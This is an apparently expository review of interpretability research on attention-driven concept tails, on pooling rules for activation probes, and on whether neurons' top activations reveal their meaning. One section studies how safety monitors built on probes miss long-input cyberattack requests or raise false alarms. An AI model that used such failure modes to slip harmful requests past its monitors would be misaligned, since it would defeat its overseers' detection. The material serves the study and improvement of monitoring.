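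½ λ (e^(4Ξ) − 1) R + 2E

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest score in the input. The theorem guarantees growth only if λγ V̄ Δ is larger than this error. Because the error does not shrink for small gaps, tokens that are already far apart are the most likely to keep separating, while noise can reorder tokens that are close together. This gives a reason for only the extremes to separate even where the skew condition does little.

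The guarantee holds only for small Ξ, though. In the four-token example with γ = 0.1 and E set to zero, it covers the upper gap only if Ξ is below about 0.05, and the lower gap only if Ξ is below about 0.025. If a head gives one token twice the weight of another for reasons unrelated to the concept, their raw scores differ by 0.69, which requires a Ξ of at least 0.35. A larger γ or a wider spread of scores allows a larger Ξ. The bound describes the worst case, so gaps may well grow even where the guarantee doesn't hold.

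E has to cover all the other heads and the MLP. If an MLP neuron responds to dogs and writes along the "dog" vector, it can produce high dog scores directly, but its output would count as noise in the theory. A tail that grows with depth could come partly from such neurons.

### What can improve when the order stays the same

In the noiseless model, every token in an input passes through the same increasing function, so the tokens' scores stay in the same order. The ten highest-scoring patches of a photograph remain the same after any number of layers, and any patches a threshold picks out afterwards could have been picked out by a threshold on the original scores. The head can help locate a dog within one photograph only by making a threshold shared across photographs fit better.

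Attention can improve comparisons between inputs, because T depends on all the scores in an input. In the earlier invented example, 8 of a concept image's 200 tokens are marked and follow N(4,1), and all other tokens are N(0,1) noise. With λ = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and no sampling variation, one pass through the aligned head moves a marked token from 4 to about 4.22, while the standard deviation of the noise in the concept-free image grows from 1 to 1.02. Measured in noise standard deviations, the marked token rises from 4 to 4.13, because the marked tokens raise each other's weighted averages. About 55% of marked tokens now exceed a threshold of 4 noise standard deviations, up from 50%. A single concept-free token that happens to score 4 moves to 4.08, which is still 4 noise standard deviations.

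Attention can raise the scores of a group of false alarms in the same way. If eight patches of a wolf score 4 on the "dog" vector, the equation gives the same result as for eight patches of a dog with that score, because it doesn't include labels. The mechanism can separate a group of high-scoring tokens from scattered noise, but whether the group shows the right concept depends on the concept vector and on what earlier layers computed.

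The theorem also concerns a different skew from the one in the histograms. Goldberg and colleagues plot in-concept scores pooled across many inputs and cite a mild positive skew in early layers as support for the theory. But attention averages over all the tokens of one input, including the background. The invented image above has a skew of about 1.1 across its 200 tokens because few of them are marked. An input can therefore satisfy the condition at first even if all its in-concept tokens score about the same. In that case, the head stretches the distance between the concept and the background, not between the highest-scoring in-concept tokens and the rest. If the dog fills three quarters of the picture, the few low background scores make the skew negative. Upper gaps should then grow more slowly than lower ones, so the theory would gain support if the upper tail grew faster for small objects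 than for large ones.

None of this explains the initial asymmetry, which Goldberg and colleagues leave open. Their attention head can only enlarge existing differences between scores, so if all the scores start equal, they stay equal.

### Do trained models contain concept-aligned heads?

Goldberg and colleagues searched for aligned heads in three models: Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, for both images and text; CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions; and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a text model. For each concept, they fitted one direction at the input to attention and another just after it. They then measured how strongly each head reads along the first direction and how strongly it writes from the first to the second.

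A positive value alone would mean little, because token vectors crowd along certain directions and a head may handle all of those directions similarly. The group therefore compared each head with 5,000 random directions drawn to match the covariance of the model's own vectors. They scored each head by the weaker of its reading and writing results, so it had to stand out in both. They also repeated the search for the best head with every random direction, to correct for choosing the best of many heads, and adjusted for testing many concepts and depths.

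Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model tested for it, with a median of six per concept and a maximum of nine. The procedure keeps only the best head for each concept at each tested depth, and the group tested six depths in CLIP, nine in Llama for images, and eight in each text model. Because the maximum count matches the nine depths tested in Llama for images, the counts almost certainly give the number of tested depths with an aligned head. A whole model could contain more aligned heads, since a single layer could have several.

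The result is much better evidence that such heads exist than that every layer has one. Aligned heads become less common towards the final layers. Even at the Qwen depth with the most aligned heads, the search found none for amusement, gratitude or joy. A weak head might not pass the test, so a failed search doesn't rule one out, but it leaves the assumption unconfirmed at those depths.

A head can also pass a significance test without acting mainly on the concept. It can respond to the "dog" direction more strongly than to nearly all random directions while most of its attention pattern depends on position, grammar or other objects. The noisy theorem requires the remainder to be small, which is much stricter than requiring the concept part to be unusually large.

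Aligned heads are most frequent in the early and middle layers, which is roughly where scores separate. The share of in-concept tokens above the 98th percentile of out-of-concept scores rises fastest in those layers. For Llama on OpenSurfaces, a set of images labelled by material, this share peaks at about 0.4 on average. Text datasets show smaller gains in separation, and text models have somewhat fewer aligned heads. Aligned heads would produce these patterns, but so would MLPs that compute the concept in the same layers, and so could concept vectors that fit the labels better at those depths.

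### Removing the aligned heads

Goldberg and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect with an ablation experiment on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. For each model, they picked the depth with the most aligned heads. They then ranked the heads for each concept by alignment and removed them one after another, deleting each head's entire output while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they removed the same numbers of heads in 64 random orders.

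They measured the gap in average concept score between the tail and the bulk just after the attention update. The tail was the top 5% of token positions by concept score before attention, the bulk was the positions between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and both sets of positions were kept fixed. Averaged over the steps, removing aligned heads first reduced the gap more than removing heads in random orders did in 80 of 83 concept-model pairs. The three exceptions were appliance, electronic and TV in CLIP. In Llama, removing aligned heads first reduced the gap more for all three of these concepts.

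This shows that alignment in a head's weights predicts what the head does on real inputs. The prediction could have failed, since the head's other inputs might have outweighed the concept. But the group had selected heads that read and write along the concept, so removing them should shrink a gap in concept scores measured right after the same layer. The experiment does not test the theory's central claim that the gains build up across layers.

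It does not test detection either, because the tail and bulk depend on scores alone. A high-scoring wolf patch counts toward the "dog" tail even though it shows no dog. Detection could even improve as the gap shrinks if the aligned heads had mainly been causing false positives. A stronger experiment would remove aligned heads across several layers and measure how well later layers separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

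The 80 positive results aren't independent, because TV and electronic share photographs, as do car and vehicle. The count also shows only the sign of each effect, not its size. Still, a pattern this consistent is hard to explain by chance.

### A head built to match the equations

To follow the dynamics for longer, Goldberg and colleagues built artificial heads around one concept direction in a 16-dimensional space. They gave each of 200 tokens a starting score of 0.5 plus a draw from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. They then passed the tokens through the same frozen head 100 times. They repeated this with 100 random seeds.

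Raising γ and λ together made attention concentrate on the poles sooner, gaps grow faster at first, and equalization happen earlier. The next experiments fixed both at 0.1 and added noise designed to do the most harm. Noise in the query-key part delayed concentration, and noise in the output-value part delayed equalization. Together, they slowed the growth of gaps and could temporarily reverse it.

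The simulation confirms the algebra for full vectors and shows the order of the phases. It is weak evidence about trained models, because the starting scores already had a positive skew, every token began with a positive score, and each "layer" was the same head with no MLP. With λ = 0.1, the top score can also grow by a factor of up to 1.1^100, or about 13,800, over the 100 steps. Real transformers have a component that would change this behaviour.

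### Rescaling and causal masking

The equations use raw scores, but attention heads in current transformers take a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input, with each token's vector divided by a measure of its size. Suppose one token has a concept score of 3 and a vector of length 5, and another has a score of 2 and a vector of length 2.5. Dividing by length gives scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so the second token has the higher score in the head's input. The update is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the order of the raw scores.

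Rescaling also limits how far attention can concentrate. However large a token's raw score becomes, its score after division by length cannot exceed 1 (or another fixed limit, depending on the model). Doubling every vector in the residual stream leaves the head's input unchanged. The raw attention scores therefore cannot keep growing as they do in the simulation. This could delay equalization and lengthen the useful window, but it could equally stop the gaps from growing. Goldberg and colleagues also centre and normalise each layer's vectors before they measure concept scores, so growth shared by all tokens would not appear in their plots.

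Causal masking causes a different problem. In language models such as Llama, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas CLIP's image encoder lets every patch attend to every other. Masked tokens at different positions therefore average over different sets and no longer share one function T. For example, three tokens in order might have scores 1, 3 and 0.95, with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. The first token can attend only to itself, and its score rises to 1.20. The last can attend to all three, and its score rises to about 1.30, overtaking the first.

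The bounded-noise theorem doesn't cover masked attention, because a mask lowers some raw attention scores to minus infinity and the theorem requires a finite bound Ξ. At any one position, if the tokens it can attend to are held fixed, a higher starting score still leads to a more than proportionally larger difference afterwards, and the third moment still determines how the slope changes. But this narrower result doesn't guarantee that two tokens in the same text move apart, because a concept word near the end can gain from all the earlier ones, which a word at the start doesn't have.

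### Why other theories predict collapse

Several earlier mathematical studies seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, that attention makes tokens more alike. Goldberg and colleagues cite Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), who showed in *Attention Is Not All You Need* that attention without MLPs or the residual connection that adds a head's output to its input drives the matrix of token vectors towards rank one at a doubly exponential rate. At rank one, all the tokens' vectors are multiples of a single vector.

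In the scalar equation, the residual connection supplies the 1 in the growth factor (1 + λγ V̄), which makes gaps between scores grow. Without it, a gap Δ becomes λγ V̄ Δ, and the scores can collapse together. If λ = 1 and γ = 0.1, the scores 0, 0, 1 and 3 become 1, 1, 1.16 and 1.50, and their range shrinks from 3 to 0.5. The shrinkage can also speed up from layer to layer. With λ = 1, a range R becomes at most γR³/4, because a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. Starting from a range of 1 with γ = 1, three layers reduce it to at most 0.25, then 0.004, then 0.000000015.

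It does not prevent tokens from becoming alike in relative terms, as equalization shows. *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) and *Dynamic Metastability in the Self-Attention Model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) treat tokens as particles that attract one another through attention. According to Goldberg and colleagues' summary of this work, tokens form clusters, some become leaders that others gather around, and the system can stay in metastable arrangements for a long time before collapsing.

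A separated tail would be a similar temporary arrangement. However, Dong and colleagues and the Geshkovski papers follow whole vectors, while Goldberg and colleagues follow one coordinate of each vector. Tokens can merge along the "dog" direction and still differ in colour, position or grammar, so equalization of one concept's scores is weaker than rank collapse. Long-lasting clustering of whole vectors also doesn't show how long a tail can last along any one direction. That depends on the γ and λ of the heads involved and on the scores they receive. In the four-token example, a γ only a few times larger can close the window.

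## How reliable are the highest scores across different tasks, on long inputs and on unfamiliar data?

Researchers who monitor language models for harmful requests or false answers need one score per text. Several groups have compared ways to compute it from the token scores of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A linear probe is a linear separator, so its token scores are concept scores for whatever the labels describe. Max pooling, which takes the highest token score, works better than the alternatives in some comparisons and worse in others, depending on the task, the probe's training and the length of the input.

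Most of the studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, so a high value does not guarantee that a threshold tuned on one kind of text will work on another.

### Six ways to pool

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules. The table applies them to the five token scores used earlier: 0, 0.1, 3, 0.2 and −0.3.

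| Rule | Score of the whole input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Max | Highest token score | 3 |
| Mean | Average token score | 0.6 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −0.3 |
| Softmax | Average with weights proportional to e^(score/φ) | 0.94 for φ = 5, 2.5 for φ = 1 |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over any T neighbouring tokens | 1.6 for T = 2 |
| Attention | Average with weights from a second learned direction | Depends on that direction |

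Softmax lies between the mean and the maximum, and a smaller φ moves it towards the maximum. The attention rule is more flexible because it can give the highest-scoring token almost no weight.

Using the maximum only after training can let through stray high scores that training with max pooling would have penalised directly. Suppose one token in a harmless text of 1,000 tokens scores 10 and the rest score 0. Under mean pooling the text scores 0.01, so training barely corrects the stray token. If the maximum is then used with the same probe, the text scores 10. Goldberg and colleagues use the maximum only after training, for detection.

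Some studies also pool vectors before scoring them, and *PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 pooling strategies that do this. The order of pooling and scoring makes no difference for a linear probe with mean pooling, but it does for max pooling. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 1) and a text has two tokens, (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Each token scores 0, so the highest concept score is 0. Taking the highest value in each coordinate first gives (3, 3), which scores 6 even though neither token points towards the concept.

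### Texts of ordinary length

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could lead to serious harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, while most of the six test sets contained real texts, such as medical notes and chats. Each probe was trained with its own pooling rule.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed little from each other. The last token did poorly throughout. Max pooling and the maximum over rolling windows of 40 tokens nearly matched the top three on MTS, a medical dataset, but not in general. The group suggests that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all its tokens, while in MTS they may depend on particular words.

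A single word triggered one of their false alarms. The attention probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it once the group removed the word "emergency". Max pooling would be at least as prone to this kind of error, because low scores on the other tokens cannot lower the maximum.

This is fairly strong evidence against relying on the maximum for every concept, since the comparison holds the model and data fixed and trains the max probe with its own rule. But the result may not extend to concepts like a dog, which occupies particular patches of a picture, because "high-stakes" describes a whole conversation. Even the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, despite a mean AUROC above 0.91.

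For hallucination detection, by contrast, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that max pooling did better than mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with average AUROC gains of 0.015 to 0.021. Both methods were tested in networks that learn their own token features, with the same architecture, feature dimension and tuning budget. The result makes sense if answers are often false because of one wrong name or date. However, the network takes the maximum of each feature separately before classifying, and it can learn features whose maxima are useful. The result therefore supports looking for local evidence, but not the claim that a fixed concept vector's highest scores are informative without such training.

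Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token can work less well if the direction was not fitted that way. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes directions fitted at the last token of a text and compares scores from the last token, the maximum over tokens (max pooling) and the mean over tokens (mean pooling). Max pooling had a lower AUROC than the last token in all six combinations of concept and model, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Mean pooling had a slightly higher AUROC than the last token for sentiment, by 0.006 to 0.015, but the difference was not significant. The paper attributes the loss to fitting at one position and scoring at every position, and does not test directions fitted on all tokens.

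In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) fit directions on all tokens. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Google's Gemma-2-2B and two in its Gemma-2-9B. For each concept they had 144 training texts, half written by GPT-4o mini to include the concept, and they gave every token the label of its text. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference between the mean positive and mean negative vectors, and 0.940 for a linear probe. SAE features reached 0.695 when the group chose them by their existing descriptions, and 0.917 when it chose the feature whose max-pooled activations best matched the training labels.

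These results would support max pooling if it produced them, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it did. The methods section describes taking the maximum of the token scores, while the results section describes taking their mean, and the paper does not compare the two. The task may also suit the maximum unusually well. Wu and colleagues note that their list of concepts leans towards ones tied to single tokens, and a classifier using only word counts reached 0.914.

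Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained probes on ChatGPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens (max pooling) before training the probes lowered performance on raw activations but raised it substantially on the activations of an SAE with about 512,000 features. Their explanation is that a maximum makes sense only where single coordinates are meaningful, as SAE features are meant to be.

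That negative result comes from taking the maximum of each raw coordinate, and the highest values of different coordinates can come from different tokens, as in the (3, 3) example. It therefore does not count against max-pooled concept scores. It also does not hold in every study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each coordinate too, for text about companies' environmental, social and governance conduct. Max pooling was the best of three rules on the social and governance tasks, while using the last token was best on the easier environmental task.

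Sentiment was also an exception in Tillman and Mossing's experiments, where max-pooled SAE probes trained on few examples did worse than probes on the last token alone. They suggest that the model gathers most of a review's sentiment at the final token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Attention can thus move the evidence to a known position, and taking the highest score across all tokens then adds little.

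Learned weights do not always solve the problem. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling was consistently worse than plain averaging at predicting safety labels for models' answers. Balancing the two classes in training did not remove the disadvantage.

### Inputs of nearly a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurements of the effect of input length in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, with attacks under 10,000 tokens, and also chose the thresholds on short inputs. They then tested the probes on long inputs, mostly source code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

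Apart from the linear probes, all of them first pass each token's vector through a small MLP, so a token's score is no longer a dot product with one concept vector. Each probe also has several heads, usually ten. In the version called MultiMax, each head h has its own value vector v_h, and the input's score is

Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

where y_j is the MLP's output for token j. "Max" in the table means this rule.

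| Pooling in training | Pooling in use | Short harmless inputs flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Mean, linear probe | Max of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention | Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention | Max | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
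| Max | Max | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Max, 20 heads | Max | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling windows | Rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Rolling windows | Max | 0.5% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | Attention | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Averages fail on long inputs because they dilute the evidence. If a request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and 900,000 other tokens score 0, the mean is below 0.001. Attention dilutes the evidence more slowly. Suppose each token of the request gets about 3,000 times the weight of a background token, a difference of 8 before the softmax. The request then receives 99.7% of the weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, but only 25% in one of 900,000. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe's problem on long inputs was missed attacks, although they introduce MultiMax as a fix for false alarms.

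Using the maximum score avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on longer inputs. When the group used the maximum score from an attention-trained probe, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.9% on short inputs to 44% on long ones. About 30 independent short inputs would together have roughly the same chance of at least one false alarm.

For the ten-head probe trained with max pooling, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short inputs to 7.8% on long ones, as expected if a long input had as many chances of a false alarm as about 27 short ones. Training with the maximum therefore seems to have lowered the rate at every length without slowing its growth with length. The 20-head version flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Results for several probes that used the maximum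 as their score varied widely between starting points, so differences between single rows of the table are uncertain.

One of the main remedies was a rolling-window probe, which takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A short request can still stand out, while one stray token usually counts for less. The false-alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.2%. A probe trained with rolling windows but used with a plain maximum still had a rate of only 1.9%. The test set had 812 long harmless inputs, so the 1.2% and 1.9% rates amount to 10 and 15 false alarms, too close to rank the two versions.

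An earlier remedy, the moving average in the table's second row, needs no new training. It takes a running average of a mean-trained probe's token scores, giving half the weight to the newest token, and uses the highest value that average reaches. It caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite and test programs, to search for better probes. It produced rules similar to MultiMax without starting from one. The final probe flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs and missed 4.8% of long attacks.

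Attention pooling also worked well once the training data included long inputs, with false positive and false negative rates just above 1%, but training cost 22 times as much. So the attention probe failed on long inputs because of both its short training data and its pooling rule, and a probe can perform well without taking a maximum.

These results support the tail claim in a limited sense. Each test input combines a short request with a large amount of code, so the evidence for an attack necessarily sits in a small share of the input, and a detector has to focus on a few tokens. The test doesn't address whether only a few tokens within the request itself carry the evidence.

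Taking the maximum loses its advantage when texts are the same length in training and use. Kramár and colleagues also ran their probes on Gemma-2-9B with shorter texts on subjects such as ethics, news and truthfulness. The ordinary ten-head attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the version that used MultiMax in both training and inference.

### Large activations on unfamiliar images

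New data can differ from training data in ways other than length. In image recognition, an influential earlier result linked unusually large activations to unfamiliar inputs. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) studied the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older design than the transformer) trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The average activation was nearly the same for every unit in that layer on familiar kinds of images, but it varied much more between units on photographs from outside those classes, and some units had sharp positive peaks.

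The network's confidence score combines the contributions of all these units, so a few very high activations can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. ReAct limits this by replacing each activation x with min(x, c), where c is a percentile of the activations on familiar images. The main measure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

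| Clipping point | Unfamiliar images accepted | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th percentile | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th percentile | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th percentile | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th percentile | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Clipping activations at the 99th percentile produced about half of the best improvement and left accuracy unchanged. The exact size of the largest activations was therefore a misleading sign of whether an image was familiar, and it wasn't needed to tell the classes apart. Clipping at the 65th percentile was worse than not clipping, so moderately high values carried useful information. The benefit also varied by dataset. The share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell from 55.7% to 20.4% for photographs of plants and animals, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% for textures.

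This result does not refute the claim about concept scores, because ReAct clips single units to recognise unfamiliar images, not to find a concept. It also discards only how far a unit exceeded the limit, not the fact that the unit was high. Clipping concept scores at any value above a max-pooling detector's threshold would not change the detector's decisions. The result does fit the earlier point that a higher score is not always stronger evidence.

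Sun and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and transformers may behave differently. The transformer studies with unfamiliar data measure pooling instead of clipping. In one of them, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic texts and tested them on mostly real data, where broad pooling was more consistent.

Tillman and Mossing tested probes for harassment and violence on data in a different language or format from the training data. In two of four comparisons, max-pooled SAE probes did worse on this unfamiliar data than last-token probes on raw activations that had done equally well on familiar data. The weakness appeared mainly when the test moved from English to other languages. But the probes differ in both their activations and their pooling rule, so the loss could come from SAE features responding less reliably in other languages rather than from taking the maximum.

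## Do a neuron's or feature's strongest activations show what it represents?

Neurons and SAE features don't come with labels, unlike probes, which are trained on labels that tell researchers in advance what a high score is meant to indicate. To interpret a neuron or feature, researchers usually run a large collection of texts or images through the model, rank them by how strongly they activate the unit, and name the unit after whatever the top examples have in common. If the top twenty texts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, they call it "the Golden Gate Bridge feature".

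Giving a unit such a name implies that it is both specific to the concept and sensitive to it. Specificity is the share of the unit's activations that occur where the concept is present, and sensitivity is the share of the concept's occurrences that activate the unit. These are the precision and recall described earlier for the dog detector, applied here to a single unit. (In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative.) Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, 90 of them about dogs, in a collection with 1,000 dog tokens. Its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 9%. A unit's top examples give evidence only about its specificity at the top of its activation range.

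### From image regions to automated explanations

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made the inspection of top examples quantitative for convolutional image networks. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images (a share of all positions, unlike the tail fraction δ). They compared the positions above that threshold with regions that people had labelled with visual concepts. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that is both above the threshold and labelled, divided by the area that is either.

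*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a unit counted as a concept detector with an IoU of only 0.04, and that the best examples shown reached 0.30. Bau and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold at other cut-offs. A low IoU is hard to interpret because it combines specificity and sensitivity. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and includes every marked position (0.5% of the total), specificity is perfect, but the IoU is 0.5/5 = 0.10. If the concept covers 0.5% of positions, a unit can reach 0.04 with fewer than 8% of its marked positions on the concept. A unit that passes may therefore respond mostly to something else, even where its activations are strongest.

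The method also needs a list of concepts, and a unit that responds to a concept not on the list scores badly. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a list. A language model reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on, as outlined in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). A model then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

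An explanation's score depends on the text used to test it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity* that Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mixture of top examples and random samples. For a unit that rarely fires, this mostly tests whether an explanation can tell large activations from zero. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on dog words (0.1% of tokens), 4 on legal terms (1% of tokens) and 0 on everything else. Its top examples are all dog words, so on 50 top tokens and 50 random ones, the explanation "dogs" is wrong on an average of about 0.5 tokens. It scores almost perfectly even though it misses the legal terms, which are 10 of every 11 tokens that activate the neuron.

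Even with this scoring, the vast majority of the explanations scored badly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did, according to OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted under the same title. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations against a stricter standard, that a neuron should fire on all and only the texts that mention the concept. Even the explanations with the most confident scores had high error rates.

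### Can people predict what activates a unit?

Human experiments avoid the need to put a unit's meaning into words. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then asked them which of two new images activates it more. The study covered 767 randomly chosen units in nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

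In the easiest version, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who knew the answer in 60% of trials and guessed in the rest would do equally well. A unit's top examples therefore help people recognize its other top examples, but many units remain unclear even in this easiest version. Synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than photographs in every model. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

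Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder by choosing new images with less extreme activations, and report that performance "breaks down dramatically". This suggests that seeing only the extremes teaches people little about the middle of a unit's range. But part of the drop would occur even for someone who knew exactly what the unit represents, because two images with similar activations are harder to rank than two opposite extremes.

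### Specificity at different activation levels

Bricken and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied a few features whose concepts a computer can recognise from the characters alone. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio calculated from their shares.

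| Activation of the feature | Tokens in Arabic script | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 25% | about 260 |
| Any value above zero | 81% | about 3,300 |
| Above 5 | 98% | about 38,000 |

This is the clearest support for trusting strong activations, because Arabic script can be defined without interpreting the top examples. Weak activations are informative too, since even a barely active feature raises the chance that a token is Arabic from 0.13% to 25%.

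An automatic label can also make a feature's weaker activations look less specific than they are. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues examined random examples where the feature and the label disagreed. In all but two, the feature had responded to DNA that the label's strict definition missed, for instance because of a space between the letters.

Top examples were a much less reliable guide to what the model's neurons represent. The group searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one Arabic example. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. So a concept can be almost absent from every neuron's top examples and still be easy to detect from a combination of neurons.

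To test less convenient concepts, a member of the group scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and judged whether the examples in an interval fitted the unit's overall explanation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis, while the median feature interval scored 12. The group regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. Examples from higher intervals fitted the explanations better than those from lower ones. He scored only 412 intervals from 162 units, or about 2.5 of the 11 intervals per unit.

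In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They picked four features with simple meanings, including the Golden Gate Bridge and neuroscience. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (the description is completely irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits cleanly). The strongest activations all fitted their descriptions well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened. This evidence is weaker than the Arabic result because the rater was a language model and the group had chosen features that were easy to describe. Also, if researchers name a feature after its top examples, we should expect other strong activations to fit the name best.

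*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same ratings to argue that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is misleading. Claude 3 Opus rated text at the feature's median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The post estimates by eye that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

A feature can look consistent in most intervals of its activation range and still be inconsistent on most of the tokens that activate it, because equal intervals contain very unequal numbers of tokens. For example, if a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the largest is 10, the lowest of 11 equal intervals contains about 60% of the activations, while the upper half of the range contains 0.7%.

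Whether this undermines the name depends on why specificity falls at weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature's strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or that the feature might fire most strongly on central examples of its concept and weakly on related ideas. In both cases the top examples would identify the concept correctly. Weak activations might also come from interference between overlapping features or a flaw in the SAE. Or the name might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weaker activations, in which case the top examples caused the error. Someone who saw only a rain gauge's highest readings, which all come from storms, could similarly conclude that it measures storms rather than rain. The bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges, which fits either a bridge feature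 with weak associations or a landmark feature that responds most strongly to this bridge.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a case where the top examples themselves changed meaning. BERT is a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. The group took its final-layer output vector for a summary token placed before each sentence and called each of the 768 coordinates a neuron, though these are not MLP neurons.

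Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and bags.

To test how common this is, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

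| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The random directions are stronger evidence against using top activations to determine what a neuron represents. Nobody had trained or selected these directions to represent anything, but their top sentences looked as meaningful as the neurons'. A shared pattern among a direction's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the direction matters to the model.

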